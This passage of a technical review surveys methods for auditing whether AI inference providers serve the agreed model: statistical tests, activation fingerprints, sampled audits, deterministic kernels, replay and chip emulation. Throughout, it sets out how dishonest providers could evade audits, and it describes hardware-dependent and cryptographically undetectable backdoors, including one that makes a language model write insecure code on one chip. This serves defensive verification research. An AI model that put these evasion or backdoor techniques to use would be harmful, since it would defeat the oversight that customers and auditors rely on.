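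Detecting the higher temperature required a different test, cross-entropy. A temperature of 1.1 makes unlikely tokens slightly more common throughout the text. Cross-entropy measures this directly, and it detected the change. A provider can evade this test by lowering the temperature again, but that would undo the change.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such tests side by side. This takes little extra computation once the auditor has the individual scores, but false alarms add up across tests as they do across checks, so each threshold has to be looser. The experiments detected faults whose nature the researchers already knew. They show that the simple average discarded useful evidence, but not that some combination of scores will expose any small change a provider might choose.

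### Who decides what counts as noise

The Hugging Face setup used the right weights, the right number format and the same kind of GPU as the auditor. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it still deviated at least as much as the 8-bit cache, and its average score was slightly higher than that of 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues judged these deviations too large to treat as noise and left the setup out of their main analysis. When they included it, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect, but 4-bit weights did not.

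They write that the end user must decide whether to accept such differences. More measurement wouldn't settle the matter, because the auditor already knows that the two deviations are similar in size. An auditor who excludes the Hugging Face setup will flag vendors who run the agreed model with ordinary software, but including it lets every vendor save memory with a compressed cache. A customer who cares only about the quality of the answers might accept both, while one who paid for an uncompressed cache has been cheated only if the vendor compressed it.

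For everyday use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the auditor keep one reference setup, deliberately degrade it (with an 8-bit cache, for example), and accept any deviation no larger than the one this causes. This saves testing many kinds of hardware, but it also lets vendors use an 8-bit cache or make any other change that affects the outputs similarly.

The auditor could instead ask each provider to declare its setup, then use a separate threshold for each setup. That would recover much of the sensitivity lost by pooling, although a provider might get a looser threshold by declaring a noisier setup than the one it uses. If the auditor can reproduce the declared setup exactly, it may not need a threshold at all.

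Karvonen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they audited real vendors. They sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, so nobody needed a shared seed. Groq's score fell between those of the researchers' own bfloat16 and 8-bit-cache runs, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers could correctly tell from the scores that these two were running something other than the reference, but not whether it was a cheaper model or an old template.

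A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the proper model only when a request sets the temperature to zero. Checking ordinary requests requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to disclose how its software chooses tokens. The auditor also needs the model's weights. Some providers speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. *DiFR* outlines a method for checking outputs produced this way but doesn't test it.

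### Fingerprints of the activations

If the provider records some activations along with the text, the auditor needs far fewer tokens. The activations show differences in the model's computations even when the output tokens match.

Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations of the last layer, because rounding affects large values least. Storing each activation's position and value directly would take more space, so Ong and colleagues treat each pair as a point and find a polynomial that passes through all 128. They use whole-number arithmetic to avoid adding rounding in this step. The provider stores only the polynomial's 128 coefficients and one number needed to decode the positions, which take 258 bytes in total. The auditor computes its own largest activations, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and checks that the values roughly agree.

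This worked across A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and three versions of the attention software. The worst honest runs differed by an average of 6.3 mantissa steps, within the limit of 10. But Ong and colleagues found only a small gap between 8-bit and bfloat16 computation, and thought an auditor might be able to tell them apart reliably only by using the same hardware and attention software as the provider.

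Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, has the provider compress the activations differently, by multiplying them by a random matrix that both parties know. This turns thousands of numbers into perhaps eight. The compression roughly preserves distances between lists of numbers, up to a known scale, so the auditor can compress its own activations in the same way and measure the distance between the two short lists. The method detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens.

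Fingerprints also have to be larger when honest runs vary. The figures below are the bytes per token each method needed to detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| | Provider and auditor both on H200s | Provider on an A100, auditor on an H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | 0.28 | 7.25 |
| TOPLOC | 0.56 | 32 |

When the auditor used a different GPU from the provider, one method needed about 26 times as much data and the other about 57 times as much. Even 32 bytes per token is little data, so the auditor can recover the lost sensitivity by storing more, whereas collecting more text couldn't recover it in the temperature test.

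Neither kind of fingerprint shows how the provider chose the tokens. A provider can write an answer with a small, cheap model, run the proper model once over the finished text, and submit the activations from that run. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to pay for running the proper model. But they also say that processing finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, so cheating this way might still save money. They recommend combining fingerprints with the seeded test, which does check the choice of tokens.

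### Tests that need only the text

If a vendor won't record activations or share a seed, the auditor can only use a black-box test, which statistically compares the vendor's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. In one well-known version, model equality testing, the auditor collects answers from both sources and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree more than answers from different sources, the models probably differ.

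Such tests often miss small changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Model equality testing detected the 8-bit versions of smaller models in fewer than 20% of trials, even when those versions produced every answer. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either, because the models could name their family at best, and a system prompt could make them give a false name.

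Honest vendors also vary more when the auditor can see only text. They choose their own temperatures, penalise repeated words and add system prompts, often without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed for this situation. It gives each answer the score

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the auditor's copy gives the answer. The test first finds the one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to an average of zero, which absorbs most differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. An answer from another model tends to stay surprising at any temperature.

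To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and finds the count that only 5% of those audits exceed. As in TAO, the highest value across configurations becomes the threshold, so accepting more configurations can only loosen the test. With thresholds set this way and 200 requests, two older methods, model equality testing and a rank-based test, never caught a vendor who answered 10% of requests with a different model.

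*API-TAIL* did much better. It caught such vendors at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, while flagging at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest services. It had trouble when Qwen3.6-27B, an older release, was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B. On longer answers, it caught the substitution 69% of the time when the old model came from one vendor, but never when the old model came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. The test also counts 8-bit weights as honest, so it isn't meant to find the kind of quantisation that Token-DiFR is meant to find.

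*Ventor-QTest* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, accepts only the official service as a reference. The researchers sent each of 12 prompts 50 times and measured how far the distribution of answers was from the official one, after subtracting the difference expected by chance from 50 samples. In the results reported by the Chinese news site Sina (2026), the official service scored almost zero against itself, while all six third-party services scored between 0.12 and 0.57, which were statistically significant differences. The test can't distinguish a quantised model from one that merely runs with other settings. It flagged every vendor because its reference was strict, whereas the older tests in *API-TAIL* couldn't flag any because the reference there included a broad range of honest configurations.

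Black-box tests are better suited to detecting a completely different model, and there is evidence that some sellers do swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 services from unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed an identity test and another 3 deviated substantially from the official model. Several tests from 2026 target this kind of fraud:

- *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions tried and flagged none of 16 honest controls, although 16 controls can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.
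- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by habits that show in a single token, such as their favourite "random" numbers.
- *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts, but needs trusted access to the models it might be using instead.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether outputs reveal a model's precision. It distinguished services that declared different number formats for the same model using only their text, perfectly for one model and only moderately well for another. But each format came from a different vendor, so the differences it detected may have had nothing to do with precision.

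A vendor can also try to recognise the audit. If the test uses a fixed list of questions, the vendor can send those to the proper model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Ventor-QTest* acknowledges that no black-box method, including its own, fully solves this problem. Shared seeds help because, as *DiFR* points out, they let an auditor check any logged request afterwards. The vendor has to answer before it knows which of a customer's ordinary requests the auditor will choose.

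## Rare changes and models that depend on the hardware

Checking requests at random works well if the provider changes many answers, but much less well if it changes very few. Random checking may not work at all if the agreed weights themselves produce the harmful behaviour, because the provider then runs every request correctly.

### How IMMACULATE audits a sample of requests

The audit in *IMMACULATE* targets providers who cut costs or overcharge. They might serve a smaller model, use fewer bits than agreed, or bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never produced. An audit has four steps:

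1. The auditor sends a request that looks like any customer's. The provider returns the answer with its usual commitment to the logits.
2. The auditor immediately reveals its identity and asks for a proof.
3. The provider reruns the request in float32, forcing the model to choose the same tokens and experts as before. Otherwise a single flipped token could make the rest of the two runs incomparable.
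4. At each choice, the provider computes the distance between the committed logits and those of the rerun. It does this in a protected area of a processor, so the auditor can trust the distances without seeing the weights.

These distances make up the logit distance distribution, or LDD. The main measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the committed logits give "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and the rerun gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05.

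Rounding in bfloat16 rarely produces a large distance, but computing with fewer resources does so much more often. The table shows how often the distance exceeded 0.1 in the paper's tests.

| Model | Honest bfloat16 | 8-bit version | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

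Because a provider may cheat on only some requests, the auditor judges each one separately and flags it if too many of its distances are large. This test caught 42% to 99% of the requests answered by a smaller model, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those answered by an 8-bit version.

The detection rates for 8-bit versions are low because the threshold is strict. The paper estimates that the threshold flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000. It extrapolates this figure from the most extreme honest results, because the tests covered only a few thousand requests. Without extrapolation, seeing no false alarms in 3,000 requests would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below one in 1,000.

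### How many audits it takes

A low detection rate is enough if the provider cheats often. Let α be the share of requests that the provider alters, and d the chance that an audit of an altered request catches it. One random audit then succeeds with probability αd, and N independent audits all fail with probability (1 − αd)^N. Setting this equal to η, the accepted chance of missing every altered request, gives

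N = ln(η) / ln(1 − αd).

With d = 1% and η = 5%, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits if the provider alters 10% of requests, and about 300 million if it alters one in a million. The number of audits does not depend on how many requests the service handles.

The formula assumes no false alarms, which is reasonable for 3,000 audits but not for 300 million. The table shows what to expect if one honest request in 100,000 triggers a false alarm.

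| Share of requests altered | Audits needed | Expected detections | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3 | 3 |
| One in a million | 300 million | 3 | 3,000 |

In the last row, the auditor could not pick out the three real detections from the false alarms, whose number would vary by about 55 from one set of audits to the next. To notice the extra alarms with error rates of 5%, the auditor would need about a trillion audits and would have to know the false-alarm rate to better than one part in a thousand.

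To detect frequent cheating, *IMMACULATE* proposes running about 3,000 audits a day and failing a provider that gets more than three flags. If the estimated false-alarm rate is right, an honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in 10 million. A provider that alters 10% of requests would fail on about 35% of days if each altered request has a 1% chance of being flagged when audited. Its chance of passing every day for a month would be about two in a million.

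The proofs take 400 to 900 times as long as the original answers. For a service that handles billions of requests, 3,000 audits a day add negligible work. But 300 million proofs would take at least as long as 120 billion ordinary answers.

Auditing the same record twice gives the same result, so each altered request offers only one chance of detection, however many audits the auditor runs. With d = 1%, a provider who alters a single request has a 99% chance of escaping even if the auditor checks everything. The provider must alter about 300 requests before a full check has a 95% chance of catching it. If a more sensitive check raised d to 100%, auditing a single altered request would be enough to catch the provider. The auditor would then need only 3 million audits for a 95% chance of catching a provider who alters one request in a million.

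### Cost-cutting and targeted harm

*KBF* identifies the price gap between flagship and budget models as the incentive for secret substitution, but a provider has to substitute often to save much money. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day at a cost of one cent each, and a cheaper model halves that cost. Using the cheaper model for 10% of requests saves $500,000 a day, while using it for one in a million saves $5.

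Even so, a provider can lower its risk of being caught by cheating on fewer requests. In *API-TAIL*, which tests only the returned text, the auditor sent 200 requests to a service that sometimes replaced Gemma-4-31B-it with a cheaper model from the same family. With short answers, the test always caught the service when 25% of requests went to the cheaper model, 89% of the time at 10%, and 29% at 5%.

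A provider who wants to harm someone or profit from one particular answer may need to alter only one request. *IMMACULATE* excludes this case by assuming that a dishonest provider alters at least 10% of requests and avoids attacks that raise its own costs. Under those assumptions, the paper argues that a provider gains nothing by committing to false logits, because it could produce more convincing ones only by running a better model.

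A provider with a particular target may be willing to run the proper model and then alter one token. It would have to commit to logits that make the new token likely, but in a 1,000-token answer this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of large distances. The chance of detecting the change may therefore be well below the 1% assumed above.

The auditor may also be sampling the wrong requests. The α in the formula is the share of altered requests among those the auditor might check. If the auditor writes its own prompts and the provider tampers only with one customer's answers, that share is zero. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) allows for a provider that is more likely to substitute another model on some prompts than on others, and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But a provider that chooses which customers to target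 by account can leave the answers to the auditor's prompts unaltered, however natural those prompts look.

Customers can avoid this problem by having their own past answers audited, since they receive a commitment with every answer. They can also focus the audits on the answers that matter most. If one request in a thousand involves a payment, and the provider tampers only with payments, auditing only those requests raises α from one in a million to one in a thousand. That cuts the number of audits needed from 300 million to 300,000, provided there are enough altered requests.

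### Models whose answers depend on the chip

A provider can also commit to weights that already contain the unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't need to alter any requests. For example, in the attack by Möller and colleagues described earlier, the weights make the answer to a chosen input depend on the chip.

The experiments covered three image classifiers on five NVIDIA setups from three generations of chips. The attack worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of setups that computed different numbers. It failed only where two setups gave identical results, as an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100 did for one of the classifiers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the change.

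The attack also worked in float32. Higher precision reduces an honest provider's rounding errors, but an attacker who controls the weights can reduce the margin too. The main limit was the number of chosen inputs. The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four inputs in the same model, but became ineffective with more.

Möller and colleagues then tested several defences:

- **Noise in the input.** Small random changes to the image had little effect until they reached about 1,000 steps of the number format. Beyond that, the attack quickly became less effective. In float32, 1,000 steps is only about 0.01% of a number's value, so larger noise might still be harmless to accuracy.
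- **A different batch size.** Depending on the model and the chips, the attack's success rate stayed near 100% or fell to around 50%, 20% or 0%. An auditor can't rely on this defence.
- **Lower precision.** Running some of a float32 model's operations in a 16-bit format stopped most attacks, but not all.
- **Brief fine-tuning.** One training step on 256 ordinary images removed the effect in most cases, and further steps removed it in nearly all.

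| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% still worked | about 10% | about 20% |
| One fine-tuning step | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three fine-tuning steps | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Möller and colleagues recommend changing the model in this way before using it. The new weights will no longer match the original commitment, so someone independent of the attacker has to publish a new one. This rules out the provider if the provider is under suspicion. The tests did not include an attacker who had prepared for fine-tuning.

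### Tests on language models

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) showed in *FloatDoor* that an attacker can also make a language model's behaviour depend on the platform, for inputs in general instead of a few chosen ones.

In the most serious test, Qwen3-8B wrote code for a set of difficult security-related tasks. 49% of its programs were vulnerable on the A100, the attacker's target, compared with 15.7% on the H200, which stood in for the auditor's machine. The H200 result was close to the 11.8% for a comparison version without the insecure-code training. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

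Running the model in float32 removed the effect almost completely, as did deleting the smallest 10% of its weights. But Loose and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which Qwen3-4B marked its answers with an invisible character identifying the platform. They did not repeat the test with insecure code, and they warn that an attacker who expected these defences might get around them. Möller and colleagues' float32 results also suggest caution about treating higher precision as a general fix. Loose and colleagues fixed the batch size at one, so it is unclear how well the effect would persist with the changing batches of a busy server.

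### Correct execution and acceptable behaviour

An audit can confirm that a provider ran the committed weights correctly, but the weights may still be unsafe. For example, one of Möller and colleagues' classifiers can label the same image differently on two chips. If the provider uses one chip and the auditor uses the other, the disagreement looks like an ordinary near-tie. An auditor who uses the provider's chip gets the same label and has even less reason to be suspicious.

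The language model is easier to detect if the auditor uses a different chip from the provider. If the provider returns insecure code from an A100, an auditor who runs that code through the model on an H200 may find some of its tokens very unlikely, and the distances could exceed the tolerance. An auditor who exactly reproduces the provider's setup would get the same numbers and pass the answer.

Calibration can also hide the problem if the auditor sets its tolerance by running the tampered model on both chips, because the auditor may mistake the unusually large gap between their results for normal hardware variation. Comparing that gap with the gap for a trusted model of the same design would be safer.

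Cryptographic proofs have a similar limitation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a proof can be valid even when the committed weights make a supposedly large model do only the work of a much smaller one.

An auditor therefore has to test the model's behaviour as well, but these tests also miss rare problems. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on random applications, but this won't reveal misbehaviour on particular applications that are rare in the sample.

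Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can secretly build the model so that a slight alteration to any application changes the decision. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. They also show that further training does not necessarily remove this hidden behaviour.

The result does not cover every method of tampering. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender can then work out what sets off the behaviour, but needs to have the weights and to obtain as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Kaneko's result does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, because these alter the weights or the random numbers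 used in training.

### Testing on production hardware

The results of a safety test on one platform may not hold on another, which Loose and colleagues describe as a gap between auditing and serving. An auditor can narrow this gap by repeating the tests on the chips, software, number format and batch sizes that customers will use.

This is worthwhile even if nobody has tampered with the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared programs for running language models while keeping the weights and hardware the same. Changing the program alone shifted one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) by 8.9 percentage points. Rounding was not the only possible cause, since some programs also added a token to the prompt or penalised repeated words by default.

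Production tests should work well against a change as broad as the one in *FloatDoor*. With about 40 independent coding tasks on each chip, an auditor would probably notice the difference between 49% and 15.7% of the code being vulnerable. The auditor should compare these rates rather than check whether the text matches, since honest bfloat16 runs often produce different text. If the provider uses several kinds of chip, the auditor has to test each one, including any added later.

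The same tests would probably miss a model that misbehaves on only one to five inputs, unless the auditor happened to include one of those inputs.

### Flagging very small margins

For those few inputs, the auditor can instead check the margins and flag any answer whose margin is so small that a change of hardware might reverse it. The provider could then rerun the request on several setups or pass the decision to a person. A flag would warn the customer not to rely on that answer, but it would not prove tampering, because near-ties also arise naturally.

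The warning's usefulness depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a limit of 0.1 nats would produce about ten flags in a 1,000-token answer. In float32, the auditor could set the limit at 0.0002 nats, ten times the typical shift between chips. If narrow margins are as common at that scale as the earlier measurements suggest, only about one in 50 answers of that length would contain a flag. An image classifier's flags are easier to follow up because it makes only one choice per image.

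Exact ties between tokens also need a rule. Pape and colleagues found that PyTorch chooses the token with the lowest number in the model's vocabulary, while the serving program LMDeploy chooses arbitrarily. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule changed one reasoning model's score on 198 science questions by 3.5 percentage points, a net difference of seven questions.

Checking for small margins may not catch a model like the one in *FloatDoor*, because it could favor its answer on each chip by a large margin and still give different answers on the two. A provider could remove the difference between chips by using kernels, such as those built by Cooper and colleagues, that give identical results on different GPU architectures. Any misbehavior would then also occur on the auditor's chip.

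## The case for demanding exact agreement

Supporters of exact agreement argue that a provider can exploit any tolerance. If an auditor accepts every result within some distance of its own, a provider can search that range for the result that suits it best. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) add in *ReplayAudit* that a provider can let small permitted changes accumulate during training until the model has shifted. Unexplained variation could also hide information or extra computation.

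An auditor can demand exact agreement because most of the variation between honest runs depends on the setup, not on chance. The auditor can remove this variation by requiring kernels that always add numbers in the same order, or reproduce it by replaying the provider's recorded setup or emulating the provider's chip in software.

Exact agreement would also let the auditor compare hashes. Cankaya proposes hashing a single set of activations, such as those of the last layer at the last token of a long text. These activations depend on the earlier computation, so changing that computation would almost certainly change the hash. Like the activation fingerprints described earlier, the hash doesn't show how the provider chose the tokens.

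### Kernels that always add in the same order

A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long sums:

- **Normalisation.** One core handles each row of numbers by itself, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The program uses one kernel configuration for every matrix shape instead of letting NVIDIA's library choose.
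- **Attention.** To write one token, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. With few requests in the batch, the program has to split this sum among several cores or it becomes very slow. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number.

Suppose there are 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary attention kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and two pieces of 500 when it is busy, which changes the rounding. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

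The kernel must also treat stored and new tokens alike. If it works in blocks of 32, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones fill four blocks when it processes them together. Processing them separately takes three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, so the grouping changes.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch still affects the results because the serving program uses the batch size to choose a kernel. The paper's system identifies which of these choices must be fixed, fixes them before the model goes into service, and keeps the fast kernels. The source code doesn't show which kernels agree. In one test, two settings of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities, while 18 settings for the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B all agreed exactly.

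Batch invariance doesn't remove differences between chips. An auditor with an A100 still can't exactly reproduce the output of a provider's H100 unless the kernels also add numbers in the same order on both chips, as Cooper and colleagues' kernels do.

### How much speed they cost

The most common objection is the slowdown, and estimates of it vary widely. Thinking Machines found its matrix multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's, and Cankaya cites this figure as the slowdown from the whole approach. But in a test of a whole server, 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Thinking Machines had put little work into speed, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a smaller slowdown with the same kind of kernels.

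*LLM-42* (2026) gives more reason for scepticism. In its tests, batch-invariant matrix multiplication peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. If one customer asks for a deterministic answer, every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels that add in the same order. One gives each text to a single core, and the other spreads a text over several cores when too few texts remain to keep the chip busy. The report calls the remaining overhead in generating tokens negligible but gives no overall percentage. *Native Interaction Models* (2026) repeats a reported overhead of under 5% for Thinking Machines' later use of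 its kernels.

A server can also keep its ordinary kernels and always run batches of the same shape, padding any empty slots. *CoRun* recommends padding, and *BlockLock* (2026) compares a fixed batch shape with vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

| Date | Source | Method | Cost compared with standard software |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Thinking Machines | First kernels, in vLLM | 62% more time |
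| September 2025 | LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% overhead |
| January 2026 | *LLM-42* | One deterministic request joining ten others | 56% lower throughput |
| April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own kernels | "Minimal" |
| May 2026 | *Native Interaction Models* | Thinking Machines' later kernels | Under 5% |
| November 2026 | *BlockLock* | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | More than double the latency |
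| November 2026 | *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% more latency |
| November 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency |
| November 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Fixed choice of fast kernels | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency |

The tests used different models, chips and loads, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the low figures come from teams that wrote or tuned software for their own models and traffic, and most of the high ones come from general-purpose modes. A large provider could probably keep the overhead to a few per cent, while a small vendor that only switches on its software's deterministic mode might need twice the hardware. Tuning also has to suit the traffic, since Xin and colleagues found that settings chosen for one type of workload could take 4.17 times as long on another.

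Some developers have a reason to accept this drawback of exact agreement even if nobody audits them. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them, and small rounding differences between the two can ruin the training. Both Thinking Machines and Xin and colleagues saw training runs collapse for this reason and stay stable once the two programs' numbers matched exactly.

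### Recording the setup and replaying it

Cankaya's approach lets the provider keep its fastest kernels. The provider records how it ran the model, and the auditor repeats the run in the same way. The record needs five items:

1. the chip model;
2. the exact weights, in the quantised form that the provider serves;
3. how the GPUs share the work, both when the model reads a prompt and when it writes an answer;
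4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each pass through the network.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, so the provider has to log only one extra whole number per pass. If the server mixes requests whose prompts it is still processing with requests for which it is already generating output, the provider must also log each request's status and length.

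In Cankaya's tests, repeated runs on the same setup matched exactly. The tests used unmodified software and prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. They covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, in bfloat16 and in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also matched one another to the last bit, so the chips didn't always have to be the same product.

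Integer-quantised weights broke this rule with some kernels but not others. One quantised version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results on every run with the Marlin kernel, but different results on each run with the ExLlama kernel, which uses atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking varied for a similar reason. A provider using such a kernel would have to replace it before anyone could replay the provider's answers exactly.

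Cankaya also measured what an auditor misses by replaying on the wrong chip. When the auditor replayed A100 runs on an H100, a different quantisation method produced a gap 21 to 27 times the normal gap between the chips. A false batch size, or a false number of GPUs sharing each layer, produced a gap no larger than normal. An auditor whose tolerance covers both chips would therefore have missed the false batch size and the false GPU count.

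Exact replay can expose a false batch size, though not always. Some neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size had no effect on how the model processed the prompt.

### Exact replay of training

Training is harder to replay because the calculations that adjust the weights often use atomic additions. DeepSeek avoids the problem by giving each core its own buffer and then adding the buffers in a fixed order.

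An earlier method made training match even on different chips. In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposed that the provider compute in float64, round each layer's results to float32, and log the direction of any rounding that might come out differently on another chip. Without the log, the provider and auditor could still round differently. For example, if the provider's chip computes 1.2349999 and the auditor's computes 1.2350001, rounding to two decimal places gives 1.23 and 1.24. With the log, the provider records "down", so the auditor also rounds down and both continue from 1.23.

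With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The provider's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. Each training step added about 20 megabytes of log for the language model and more than 90 for the classifier. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged directions per step, but nobody could predict which ones.

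The log also gives the provider some choice in how results are rounded. A provider that knows the auditor's chip and finds n results close to a rounding boundary can choose among up to 2ⁿ combinations of rounding directions. The paper describes this as a limited danger because every combination comes from the agreed data and settings. But 20 such results in a single step allow about a million combinations, and the number multiplies with each step. The paper does not establish what a provider could achieve by searching them.

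Xia and colleagues instead require the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. They audit LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The provider commits to a record of every step and regularly saves the complete training state, including the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. After the provider has sealed the records, the auditor picks steps at random and, for each one, loads the nearest earlier saved state and repeats the training from there.

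A trial on Qwen2.5-7B included three planted faults in 100 steps: a false report of the model's error, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps and accepted the first seven. It rejected the eighth because the provider had reported no change in the weights, while the replay gave a change of 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

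In further tests on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit. The deterministic kernels slowed the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% on texts of 512 tokens and by 50% on texts of 2,048. The slowdown reached 77% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Keeping the records added less than 1%.

Exact matching makes each check reliable, but the auditor still has to check a faulty step to detect the fault. If one step in 200 is faulty, ten random checks have a 5% chance of including it. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by focusing on steps whose reported figures look unusual. For the same chance of success, this cut the audit time by 49% to 67% when the provider had used the wrong learning rate. It raised the time by 38% when the provider had skipped updates, which didn't stand out in the reports. Replay also won't reveal that the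 agreed training data was harmful.

### Emulating the chip

An emulator imitates each of a chip's additions and roundings in ordinary software, so an auditor can reproduce a provider's numbers without owning the same chip. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its tensor cores add, so Badash and colleagues worked out the method by feeding the cores carefully chosen numbers.

In one test, the circuit adds three products: 1, −1 and a tiny number. The exact sum is the tiny number, but the circuit drops digits that don't fit, so the researchers made the number smaller until it vanished from the result. On chips of the A100's generation, the result included 2⁻²⁴ but not 2⁻²⁵, which shows how many digits the circuit keeps.

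Other tests revealed the order. The H100's generation adds 16 products to the running total at once, instead of the A100's eight.

The resulting program, Hawkeye, reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices with no wrong bits. It covers three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats. But it handles only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues left building it into a complete model for later.

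Cankaya's emulator covers the rest of a language model. It includes a 4-gigabyte table with the chip's answer for one exponential function at every possible 32-bit input, and a catalogue of the kernels that NVIDIA's library selects for each matrix shape. The tests used Qwen3-4B:

- The emulator matched every number in a feed-forward block, which is about half of a layer, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100.
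- It matched all 71 million numbers compared in an attention block, for a text of 4,000 tokens on an A100.
- It matched a complete pass through all 36 layers on an A100.

The emulator failed on an H100 with a 100-token text, where 38% of the numbers from one multiplication were wrong. NVIDIA's library had selected a proprietary kernel that Cankaya hadn't yet analysed. It also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya found nothing in the code of one such model that would require a new kind of arithmetic.

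Emulation is slow. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a rate of under 3.5 billion operations per second. Cankaya considers an audit of 3,200 requests, of 6,000 tokens each, to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. That audit would need about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three large server processors could do that much ordinary arithmetic in a day, and Cankaya suggests multiplying by at least ten to allow for emulation.

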